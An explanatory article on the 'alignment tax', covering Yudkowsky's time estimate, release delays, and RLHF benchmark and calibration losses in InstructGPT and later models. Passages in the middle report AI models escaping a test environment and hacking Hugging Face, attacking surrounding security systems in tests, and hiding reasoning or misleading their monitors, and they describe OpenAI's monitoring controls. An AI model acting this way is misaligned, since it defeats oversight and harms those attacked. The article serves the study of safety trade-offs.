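# The alignment tax: what making AI safe costs, and whether self-improving AI could keep that cost near zero

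## What the alignment tax is and how it is counted

The alignment tax is the extra cost of an aligned AI system, one that behaves as its makers and users intend, compared with the best unaligned system the developer could have had instead. Many papers call it the safety tax. The entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk, counts developers' time, extra computing power and lost performance as well as money. The size of the tax matters because a developer who takes precautions usually has rivals who may not. If the tax is high, developers who skip precautions pull ahead, and the world ends up using their systems.

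Most measurements of the tax concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers build these in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. This gives it broad knowledge and ability, but it doesn't reliably answer questions and may, for example, continue a question with more questions. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, including what it refuses to do. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems, such as exam questions or programming tasks, with a scoring rule.

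### The baseline

The alignment tax is a difference between two systems, so its size depends on the baseline, which is the system the aligned one is compared with. In an invented example, a company pretrains a model that answers 60 of 100 benchmark questions correctly. Ordinary post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions, raises its score to 75, and a safety step then lowers it to 72. A rival sells a model that scores 80. The company's final model scores 12 points higher than the pretrained model, so there is no tax against that baseline. The tax is 3 points against the same model without the safety step. The gap with the rival's model is 8 points.

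The 3-point difference is the useful figure for a researcher who wants to know what the safety step did. Customers see the 8-point gap, but the rival may have more chips or better data, in which case much of that gap has nothing to do with alignment. The 12-point gain is the least informative, because nobody was going to sell the raw model. A paper that uses the raw model as its baseline can still truthfully report that alignment made the model better.

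Strictly, the best unaligned alternative is the model the company would have made if its safety staff had worked on capabilities. That model might have scored 77. Nobody can observe it, so measured figures can understate the tax even when the experiment is sound.

### Where the term comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI risk, made this comparison in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017). It imagines two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power, one careful and one cutting corners, and estimates that the careful project would take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. The term "alignment tax" comes from a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* lists the talk as the earliest recorded use and notes that Christiano credited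 the idea to Yudkowsky.

Christiano's version of the tax was more about ability than time. Someone who insists on an AI system that robustly tries to do what they want may have to accept a less competent one. The tax is that difference in competence, which Christiano described as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

LessWrong's entry describes two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment destroys all of the performance, so the only choice is between an unaligned system and no system. According to the entry, the actual tax probably lies somewhere in between. The tax can also be negative, which means that alignment improves performance. A developer would adopt a measure with a negative tax even without caring about safety. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical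 AI* (2026), which discusses AI systems that follow the law, calls this case an "alignment subsidy", and Wiktionary quotes a 2023 paper in which Kornai and colleagues promise a "safety dividend".

Christiano distinguishes two responses to the tax, reducing it and getting developers to accept it, and discusses ways to reduce it in *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), the published version of the talk. The *alignment tax* entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki divides the second response into persuading individual actors and helping groups of them coordinate. Coordination is attractive because a company that accepts the tax alongside its rivals doesn't fall behind them.

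Research on reducing the tax also splits into two lines. Researchers can develop kinds of AI that are easy to align, such as systems whose beliefs a person could read and check, until they can compete with other kinds. Or they can look for low-tax ways to align the algorithms that developers already use. The industry has since committed to large neural networks, whose inner workings are very hard to read, so most work in which the tax is measured takes the second approach.

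Christiano's two responses work together. Research lowers the tax, and persuasion or coordination can raise the amount developers are willing to accept. The tax only has to fall below that amount, not to zero.

### What the cost consists of

Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, describes three kinds of alignment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a drop in ability compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the researchers' time, computing power and wages for people who rate the model's answers that a company spends on alignment. A time-to-deployment tax is the time between having a pretrained model and having one aligned well enough to release.

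AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* similarly divides competitiveness into performance, cost and date, and applies the division to whole proposals. It rates "value learning" schemes, which train a state-of-the-art system to have human values, as very competitive on performance and fairly competitive on cost. It rates them poorly on date because they are probably harder to get right than other proposals and so slower to get working. A developer could accept that delay with years to spare, but probably not with a rival three months behind.

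Uses that a model refuses are hard to count under either scheme. Suppose a developer blocks detailed questions about viruses. The model may score as well as before on general tests, cost the same to run, and be released on the same day, but a vaccine laboratory still cannot use it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* raises a similar worry, that making AI systems follow the law might mean losing applications that would benefit society.

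Some of the alignment tax arises once, and some arises every time the system runs. A training method needs inventing only once, and later models can reuse it. According to a LessWrong summary of his post, Leike suggests that the development tax may be fairly unrelated to model size. If so, it would shrink as a share of the budget as models grow. A filter, by contrast, has to check every answer. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* that external guards of this sort always add waiting time and make the system more complicated.

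Developers can sometimes turn a recurring alignment tax into a one-time one. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tried to improve the behaviour of models at the AI company Anthropic by starting each conversation with a 4,600-word text made up of 14 invented conversations with an assistant. They tested the models with and without this text on programming problems and other tasks. Small models did worse with it, presumably because it confused them. Large models, with up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), performed about equally well either way.

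By that test, the large models had almost no alignment tax. But these models could take in only 8,192 tokens, or word pieces, at a time, and 4,600 English words come to about 6,000 tokens, so the text must have filled most of the space. To fix this, Askell and colleagues trained the model further until it behaved as though the text were present even when it was absent. The extra training takes some computing power, but it is done only once and permanently frees the space.

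In the long run, it matters a great deal whether a safety measure lowers the level of ability or slows its growth. Suppose ability rises by 10 points a month on some scale. A measure that lowers ability once, by 5 points, puts the careful developer half a month behind, and the gap is the same three years later. A rule that slows research by 10% lowers ability by only 1 point in the first month, but the loss reaches 12 points after a year and 36 after three, when the careful developer is more than three months behind and the gap is still growing. Most experiments test a model at one moment, so they can detect a lower level but reveal very little about growth.

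The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt uses "safety tax" for the ratio of spending on safety to spending on capabilities. This is separate from lost performance, because a developer could have a high ratio without its models scoring lower on any test.

### The benchmark formula

Many of the published figures come from a single subtraction, which Sun and colleagues write as

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}; D_{\text{eval}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}; D_{\text{eval}})$$

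Here $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ stands for the model's parameters before safety training and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ for its parameters afterwards. $D_{\text{eval}}$ is a collection of general tests, and $\Phi$ is the model's score on them. The tax is the score before safety training minus the score after it. If the score falls from 75 to 72, the tax is 3. A negative tax means the score rose.

The baseline varies even within this one paper. The formula uses a pretrained model, but the experiments start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, two openly available models that their makers had already post-trained to follow instructions. The experiments therefore measured the effect of additional safety training on a more or less finished model, which is closer to the 3-point loss in the invented example than to the 12-point gain.

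Sun and colleagues offer a partial explanation of why safety training can lower a model's score on, say, a test of general knowledge. Training changes the model's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that most improves performance on the current objective. A step that makes the model safer may also disturb parameters that its other abilities depend on. The researchers used a small sample of general problems to estimate which directions matter for general ability, then removed the part of each safety step that lay in those directions. Their models balanced safety and general scores better than models trained by standard methods.

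They attribute only part of the tax to this interference. Poorly chosen data, a badly specified objective, a model that refuses too readily, training settings and benchmark sensitivity can all contribute. At least some of what researchers record as the alignment tax therefore comes from crude methods, and better methods can remove it.

The subtraction measures only performance loss on the chosen tests. It leaves out computing power, delay and researchers' effort, and it includes refused uses only if the benchmark contains requests of that kind. It also leaves out changes in values that the training did not target. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) reports tests of four language models on 29,568 samples, each linking a scenario, a value and an action. Interventions that moved the target value by similar amounts could shift the models' other values in markedly different patterns. As a hypothetical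 example, training a model for obedience might make it less honest, and a mathematics benchmark would not reveal the change.

### Alignment and protection against misuse

"Alignment" covers several aims, and each may have its own tax. Christiano uses the word narrowly, for a system that is trying to do what its operator wants, so such a system may fail through lack of skill and still count as aligned. In a comment on Christiano's post *AI alignment landscape* (2019), which shows the main slide of the talk, the researcher Rohin Shah observed that the tax there applies only to alignment, not to the separate task of making AI competent.

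The narrow definition of alignment excludes safeguards against misuse, which can conflict with it. A system that tries to do what its operator wants will try to help an operator who wants to build a bomb, unless the developer makes it refuse. Askell and colleagues use a broader definition, in which an aligned system is "helpful, honest, and harmless", and harmlessness includes politely refusing to help build the bomb. They acknowledge that helpfulness to the user and harmlessness to others will sometimes conflict.

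Published measurements mix the two. The safety score in Sun and colleagues' paper averages four datasets, one of which, StrongReject, tests whether a model turns down forbidden requests. A tax measured alongside such a score is largely the tax of teaching refusal. It is weak evidence about the tax Christiano had in mind, that of a capable system that reliably tries to do what its operators want. The paper's general capability score also includes a test of the helpful, honest and harmless criteria, so a quality that Askell and colleagues treat as alignment is counted as capability.

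*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) connects such disagreements to what researchers fear. Some threats come from systems that are incompetent at a task, and others from highly competent systems that are misdirected. For a researcher worried about incompetence, making a model more competent is a safety measure, and its tax is negative almost by definition. A researcher worried about an AI takeover may object to the same increase in competence.

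### Why a small tax matters under competition

A company without rivals could accept the 3-point loss in the example. Leike worries that companies in a highly competitive market cannot accept a significant alignment tax, which hinders the adoption of alignment techniques. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) likewise warn in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that a technique with a high tax might not be adopted. How large a tax a company can accept depends on how close its rivals are. If buyers always choose the top-scoring model, a company whose model falls from 75 to 72 loses the market to a rival at 74, but keeps it if the nearest rival is at 50.

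*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and argues that American and Chinese developers are already minimising the tax for the sake of speed. Its example is that major AI laboratories have shut down safety teams. The closures are some evidence about those laboratories' priorities, but they do not show how much safety work continued elsewhere in the same companies, or that rivalry between the two countries was the reason.

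Competition could become even harsher under recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. A model that is slightly worse at research because of its safety training would take slightly longer to produce its successor, so a lower level of ability could turn into slower growth in ability. The same systems might also do alignment research and find methods with a lower tax, so self-improvement could either raise or lower the tax.

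## Yudkowsky's estimate that alignment adds half again to development time

Yudkowsky estimates the cost of alignment in time rather than test scores. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, published on the explanatory website Arbital, he compares two projects trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with at least the breadth of human ability. The responsible project hurries where it can but takes enough care to keep its chance of success above 25%. The other cuts every possible corner and ends up with an unaligned superintelligence.

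The proposition is that, with the same ideas and similar computing power, the responsible project will ordinarily need at least 50% more serial time or two years more, whichever is less. Serial time is time spent on steps that have to happen one after another, so hiring more people doesn't shorten it. If the careless project takes $T$ years, then

$$T_{\text{aligned}} \geq T + \min(0.5\,T,\ 2)$$

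If the careless project takes two years, the responsible one takes at least three. The two-year cap applies once the careless project takes more than four years, so if it takes ten, the responsible one takes at least twelve, which is only 20% more.

The estimate is for fairly modest safety, since a project that just meets the 25% standard still fails almost three times in four. It also leaves out any loss of ability, although the responsible project may build something narrower than the unlimited superintelligence the careless project builds.

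### The outside view

Yudkowsky takes an outside view, which judges a project by how similar projects turned out. He lists six demands that tend to slow engineering, including safety of any kind, good behaviour in situations nobody can test beforehand, and reliable avoidance of even one catastrophic failure. He thinks that when any one of these demands is strong, it normally adds at least 50% to development time, and that a project facing two or more would be unusually lucky to add less than that.

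His examples include space probes, which need extra checking because nobody can repair them after launch. NASA produced almost bug-free code for some projects at 100 times the usual cost per line. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, kept their code small and probably spent well over 50% more time approving each function. Yudkowsky discusses OpenBSD again in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue published by his research institute, MIRI. In it, a security expert says that OpenBSD can't do a tenth of what the popular system Ubuntu does, because its developers could never review that much code. The expert repeats the 50%-or-two-years figure and calls it a "very, very optimistic lower bound".

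These examples suggest a delay is likely, but they are weak evidence for its size. Yudkowsky gives no measured schedules. The NASA figure is a cost, and a project can spend heavily on reviewers who work in parallel without taking much longer to finish. He also chose projects famous for their care.

Some of the analogies fit neural networks badly. OpenBSD's reviewers read code, but nobody writes or reads a network's parameters line by line, so its developer avoids the work of that review but also lacks the assurance it provides. The space probe is a good analogy for a system that could permanently escape control, but a poor one for a flawed chatbot that its developer can retrain next month.

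A commenter on *I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI* objects more broadly that ordinary programs are rigid and have narrow targets, so small errors break them, while trained networks are more forgiving and an aligned mind may not be a narrow target. Yudkowsky answers in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* that the danger comes from optimisation, meaning any process that selects strongly for particular outcomes. Such a process can push a system into states its designers never imagined. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, is one such process.

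Recent evidence partly supports both sides. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test in which a model given very hard hacking tasks could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its GPT-5.6 Sol model, running without the usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while its next model, Astra, never did. Yudkowsky feared behaviour like Sol's. Astra's result suggests that developers can train such behaviour away without starting again from a new design, although the test covers only a kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI already knew about.

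Yudkowsky also argues more generally against the hope that careful work might be faster. If everyone has the same tools, someone can always make a fast careful method faster by leaving out the care. This is persuasive about the direction of the effect but doesn't establish its size, since the omitted step might have taken only an afternoon. The argument also applies only to care that a developer can leave out. Even a careless developer will keep training that has a negative tax, and end up with a partly aligned model.

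### The inside view

For the inside view, Yudkowsky looks at the work itself. He reasons that nobody knows in advance which part of a new kind of system will fail, so its builders have to strengthen everything. The builders of the Space Shuttle, for example, didn't know to reinforce the O-rings, the rubber seals in its boosters. He then lists the extra work he would expect in an AGI project.

Nine years later, part of his list can be compared with a leading developer's practice. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the precautions the company introduced after the Hugging Face incident.

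| Extra work Yudkowsky expected | OpenAI's practice in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| A separate AI system inspects the main one | Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators |
| The project keeps its AI away from the internet and outside cloud services | Stronger barriers separate risky work from the internet |
| People review major events, which limits the system's speed | Staff have 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert is false; otherwise they are expected to pause the activity |
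| Trusted components can't simply be huge neural networks | AI models do much of the monitoring |
| The AI may optimise only small, relatively safe pieces of itself | OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon |

The first three rows match well. In the last two, OpenAI relies on the large networks that Yudkowsky wanted to restrict. Those restrictions would probably have been among the slowest items on his list. He expected cautious programmers to do by hand much of what a corner-cutting project would get from a system that improves itself.

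OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. This need not add 20% to development time, because a company can buy more chips. OpenAI also reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the security work, without giving a total.

### How hard alignment has to be

Yudkowsky addressed the proposition to people who accept the orthogonality thesis, the view that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. He also assumes that it is hard to specify a goal safe enough to give a superintelligence. Someone who rejects that assumption has much less reason to expect a long delay.

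The estimate depends mainly on how much of alignment comes with general ability. Yudkowsky wrote that a system which learns ordinary concepts about the world would not thereby learn to identify concepts involving human values, or to act on them. Language models have since made the first half of that claim look doubtful. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes how the company gave GPT-4 written rules and had it judge whether an answer was a proper refusal, an evasive refusal or a harmful reply. The model needed no special training for this, and OpenAI used its judgements as rewards when training GPT-4. OpenAI also reports that GPT-4's abilities sped up the company's safety work. This is good evidence that alignment takes little extra work, because a developer can now write down part of what it wants in ordinary English.

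Acting on those concepts is harder. Users could still trick GPT-4 into giving harmful answers, according to its system card, and the models that hacked Hugging Face were far more capable than GPT-4. Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, says developers have no reliable way to align their systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Fortune, 2026).

Yudkowsky's remaining argument is that people routinely underestimate how long projects will take, and that AI problems in particular have a history of looking easy. He cites the story of computer vision being assigned to two undergraduates for a summer. But the developers of the careless project will underestimate their work too, and if both projects take twice as long as planned, the ratio between them stays the same. Optimism raises the ratio only if people underestimate alignment by a larger factor than capabilities.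 That is plausible, since developers have had less practice at alignment, but Yudkowsky doesn't show it.

### Delays on record

The time cost is most visible when a release is delayed. The best-known early case is GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022 and came out in March 2023. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), after training the model, the company spent more than six months making it safer and more aligned.

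Six months would be a 50% delay if GPT-4 would have taken a year to develop without safety work, but nobody can observe how long that would have taken. Safety also accounted for only part of the six months. OpenAI says in the same document that it waited partly to understand the model's capabilities and benefits. GPT-4 also became more factual and better at following instructions than its predecessor, partly through the same post-training. A company with no interest in safety would have spent some of the time anyway to get those gains. The system card also cites concern that the launch would encourage a race between developers. But some safety work began before training ended, so the six months leave out part of the time spent on safety.

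Astra's delay was shorter. OpenAI announced on August 7, 2026, that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the model and would slow its development, according to Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. It restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on August 28. Astra's phased release began on September 3, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

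The release came 27 days after the announcement. A 27-day delay would have added 50% only if the rest of Astra's development had taken less than two months, which is very unlikely. The visible delay was therefore much smaller than Yudkowsky's minimum. But the 27 days don't include the several long-running lines of alignment research that OpenAI credits for Astra's improved behaviour. If Marks is right, the delay was also short partly because OpenAI released the model without solving the problem that Yudkowsky's responsible project has to solve.

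### Models that stay inside the company

In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. These models are far more powerful than the public ones, and staff have found them difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some reportedly hide their reasoning or give the people monitoring them a misleading account of it. The report drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the companies.

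Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Another option under debate is to keep future frontier models for internal use. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt it. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security.

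The sources are anonymous, and worried employees are probably more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Still, two dozen is a large number, and neither company disputes the central concern in its response. The report supports Yudkowsky's assumption that alignment is hard, but it can't confirm his figure because nobody quoted in it says how long a solution would take. If no solution is found, the public release of these models is cancelled rather than delayed, and the company forgoes all the revenue they would have earned.

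Safety is rarely the only reason for holding a model back. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos to a small group of companies because of the model's hacking abilities, as Axios reported in *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). A summary by AllMind AI, *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, adds that Anthropic also limited access because Mythos was very expensive to run for customers, and for strategic reasons. A voluntary federal review, which Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) mentions, may also affect release dates.

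Commercial pressure works in the opposite direction. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, points to investors who expect steadily better models and customers who could switch to cheaper, openly available ones. A company might want three months for safety work and take only one. An outsider who sees a one-month delay can't tell whether the company cut its safety work short, needed only a month, or was short of chips.

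Holding back a release costs sales, but the company's own researchers can still use the model. Anthropic has an internal system called Model 2 that it has no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff use it and Mythos "heavily" for coding, generating data and agentic work. Anthropic describes Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions that it never meant to sell, so its absence from the market is not clearly a safety cost, but its use does show that an unreleased model can contribute to research. Lost sales would eventually slow research by leaving less money for chips, but a well-funded company could keep going for some time.

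A pause in training affects research much sooner. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that when OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning in August, smaller experiments and product work continued, but its largest planned runs had to wait. Withholding a model from customers slows research less and prevents them from misusing it, but doesn't protect against what the model does inside the company. The models that hacked Hugging Face were being tested internally at the time. Precautions against what a model does internally have to slow or restrict the research itself, and delaying one model can also delay its successors.

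## InstructGPT and the cost of training on human preferences

Companies delay releases for many reasons, so the length of a delay is poor evidence of the alignment tax. A fall in test scores is easier to trace to alignment training, because researchers can test the same model before and after it. OpenAI made this comparison in 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 language model trained to follow instructions. The company used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. Other leading developers soon adopted RLHF.

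### How RLHF works

GPT-3 had learned only to continue text. In an example that OpenAI's researchers selected, the prompt asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog. GPT-3 responded with three more writing assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

Ouyang and colleagues describe the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to some of the roughly 13,000 prompts in the first dataset, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers.

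Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and produces a number, the reward. For each pair of answers, training tries to make this quantity small:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the contractor preferred, $y_l$ is the other answer and $r$ is the reward. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference in reward into the predicted probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. This probability is 50% when the two rewards are equal and about 73% when the reward for $y_w$ is higher by 1.

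In the last step, GPT-3 answered more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted GPT-3 to raise the scores. Nobody had to read these answers, so GPT-3 could train on many of them. But the reward model only approximates the contractors' judgement, and hard optimisation tends to find answers that score well without being good. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty from each score, which grew as the model moved further from the version trained on demonstrations.

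### What GPT-3 lost and how OpenAI recovered most of it

RLHF lowered GPT-3's scores on several public benchmarks. The table gives scores out of 100 for the largest version, which has 175 billion parameters, with a few solved examples included before each question.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | RLHF alone (PPO) | RLHF with pretraining mixed in (PPO-ptx) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2: questions about a passage | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
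| DROP: questions that require reasoning over a passage | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag: choosing the most sensible continuation | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows OpenAI's remedy, PPO-ptx, which keeps training the model to predict ordinary text while it learns from the reward. The full objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is

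$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The first term is the reward. The second is the penalty for drift, which compares $\pi(y \mid x)$ with the same probability under the demonstration-trained model, $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$. If the two are equal, the logarithm is zero and there is no penalty. The last term uses passages from GPT-3's pretraining data and rises as the model predicts them better. OpenAI set $\beta$, the strength of the penalty, to 0.02 and $\gamma$, the strength of the pretraining term, to 27.8. Setting $\gamma$ to zero gives RLHF alone.

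Ouyang and colleagues tested a seemingly simpler fix, a stronger drift penalty. They raised $\beta$ to 100 times its usual value on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, but the lost scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still did not fully return, and the reward fell sharply. The scores probably did not fully recover because the penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts, while the lost abilities concern other kinds of text.

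Mixing in pretraining data doubled the time this stage of training took, but the PPO-ptx run for the largest model still used less than 2% as much computation as GPT-3's pretraining.

The recovery was much weaker on DROP when the models saw no solved examples. GPT-3 scored 27.5, RLHF alone lowered this to 13.1, and PPO-ptx raised it only to 15.2. A model trained only on demonstrations scored 15.8, so imitation alone was enough to cause most of the loss. With solved examples, that model scored 35.9, slightly above GPT-3, so it had evidently not forgotten how to do the task. Without examples, it may have written fuller answers, which lose points because DROP measures word overlap with a short reference answer.

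### What the raters preferred

The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt to help it follow instructions. They even preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks that required sticking to a given text, InstructGPT models made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

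Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the models had not just learned the tastes of one group of workers. The benchmark results and the ratings differ mainly because they cover different uses. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers did with its models, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The models became slightly worse at translating French but much better at helping customers draft emails.

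### Whether larger models escape the tax

Research at Anthropic suggested that the tax might disappear as models grew. Askell and colleagues found that 14 sample conversations made models with 13 and 52 billion parameters noticeably better at writing Python programs, but made small models worse. Models of every size did slightly worse on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, though changing the format of the questions affected Lambada scores much more than the conversations did.

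Adding sample conversations is a mild intervention, and Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive ones might still make models less capable. Anthropic tested RLHF the following year. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters did worse on a wide range of tests after this training. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before when given no solved examples, and as well as before when given some. The researchers attribute this to large models' ability to learn a new skill, in this case good behaviour, without forgetting old ones.

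But the gains were modest. On programming problems, an untuned coding model with a well-chosen prompt did slightly better than one trained with RLHF. Bai and colleagues also note that they collected their human feedback on conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, which may have made the training suit large models better than small ones.

Size cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model was larger than any of Anthropic's and still lost ability. Without solved examples, RLHF alone lowered GPT-3's HellaSwag score from 78.1 to 74.3, while Anthropic's large models improved on the same benchmark. Anthropic skipped the demonstration stage, used different feedback and listed the possible answers in the question, and any of these differences could explain the opposite results.

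### Averaging the model before and after

PPO-ptx requires access to pretraining data and extra training. A cheaper remedy is to average the parameters of the model before RLHF, $\theta_0$, with those of the model after it, $\theta$:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

The number $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and anyone who has both models can choose it after training. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested this on OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. The baseline was a version already trained to follow instructions, so the figures isolate the effect of the preference stage. As training raised the reward, translation and reading comprehension steadily got worse, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined.

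The researchers compared averaging with stopping early, penalising changes to the parameters, restricting which changes training could make, and several other remedies. All of them reduced the tax, but also the reward. Averaging gave the best trade-off almost everywhere. It also beat replaying pretraining text on two of three benchmarks, even when the replayed text was four times as large as the RLHF dataset. That much text was still only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, which probably explains why replaying it did so little to reduce the tax.

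Averaging the two models works, which is surprising because a blend of two networks could easily have been worse than either. Lin and colleagues suggest that the models rely on partly different features of the text, so the average can draw on both. They expected this to help most in the layers nearest the input, which handle basic properties of words that every task needs. When they averaged only those layers, both the reward and the benchmark scores rose.

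A refined version, with different ratios for different layers, also improved Zephyr-7B-β, a larger open model. Its reading comprehension score rose from 37.5 to 38.9, and the share of its answers that GPT-4 judged better than GPT-4's own rose from 8.1% to 9.3%. The gains were small, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some of the tax remains, but part of the measured tax came from using the final model without modifying it after training.

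### Confidence and variety

The 2022 studies mostly counted correct answers. Later work has found a larger loss in calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right on about 70% of the questions to which it assigns 70% confidence. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, measured calibration error by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. Their results for Google's Gemma-3 models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, cover all of post-training:

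| Gemma-3 model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 11.2% | 14.2% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| 4 billion | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| 12 billion | 42.4% | 39.8% | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| 27 billion | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |

Accuracy changed by 3 points at most, but calibration became much worse. A calibration error of 0.48 is what one would expect from a model that is about 96% confident on average and right 48% of the time. Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, showed the same pattern. The model's confidence would give users very little help in deciding which answers to check.

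The accuracy figures also run against the pattern Bai and colleagues found, because the two smaller Gemma models gained accuracy and the two larger ones lost it. Post-training in 2025 included much besides preference training, so this doesn't refute the earlier result, but it makes "large models have no alignment tax" a poor general rule.

Hu and colleagues found that averaging the parameters from before and after post-training helps here too. For the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models, the best blend was more than 4 points more accurate than the post-trained model and recovered some of the calibration. Blends with a larger share of the original model were also more toxic, so averaging may undo some of the safety gained in post-training. Outsiders cannot try it on closed models because it requires both sets of parameters.

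Overconfidence and loss of variety may both follow from the RLHF objective. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that RLHF greatly over-represents the majority view when people disagree. Suppose a share $p$ of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the starting model gives the two equally often. If training fully maximises the reward minus the drift penalty, the model will give them in the ratio

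$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, the exponent is 50. If 51% of raters prefer A, the model gives A 88% of the time. If 60% prefer A, the model almost never gives B. Actual training stops short of this optimum, and the pretraining term in PPO-ptx works against it. But OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so there were probably many narrow preferences that RLHF could exaggerate.

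Measurements also suggest that alignment makes a model's output less varied. According to *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026), Yang and Holtzman (2025) estimated that base models have about 12 plausible next steps as they write, while aligned models have about 1.2. The same paper cites West and Potts (2025), who found that base models did better than aligned ones at producing random numbers and at games that reward unpredictable play.

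Losing some of this variety does no harm, because many of a base model's continuations are bad. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites evidence that preference-tuned models have more variety than others when only high-quality answers are counted. Some other kinds of post-training don't always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that training on example answers can leave a model either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data, although it also reports that preference training reduces variety.

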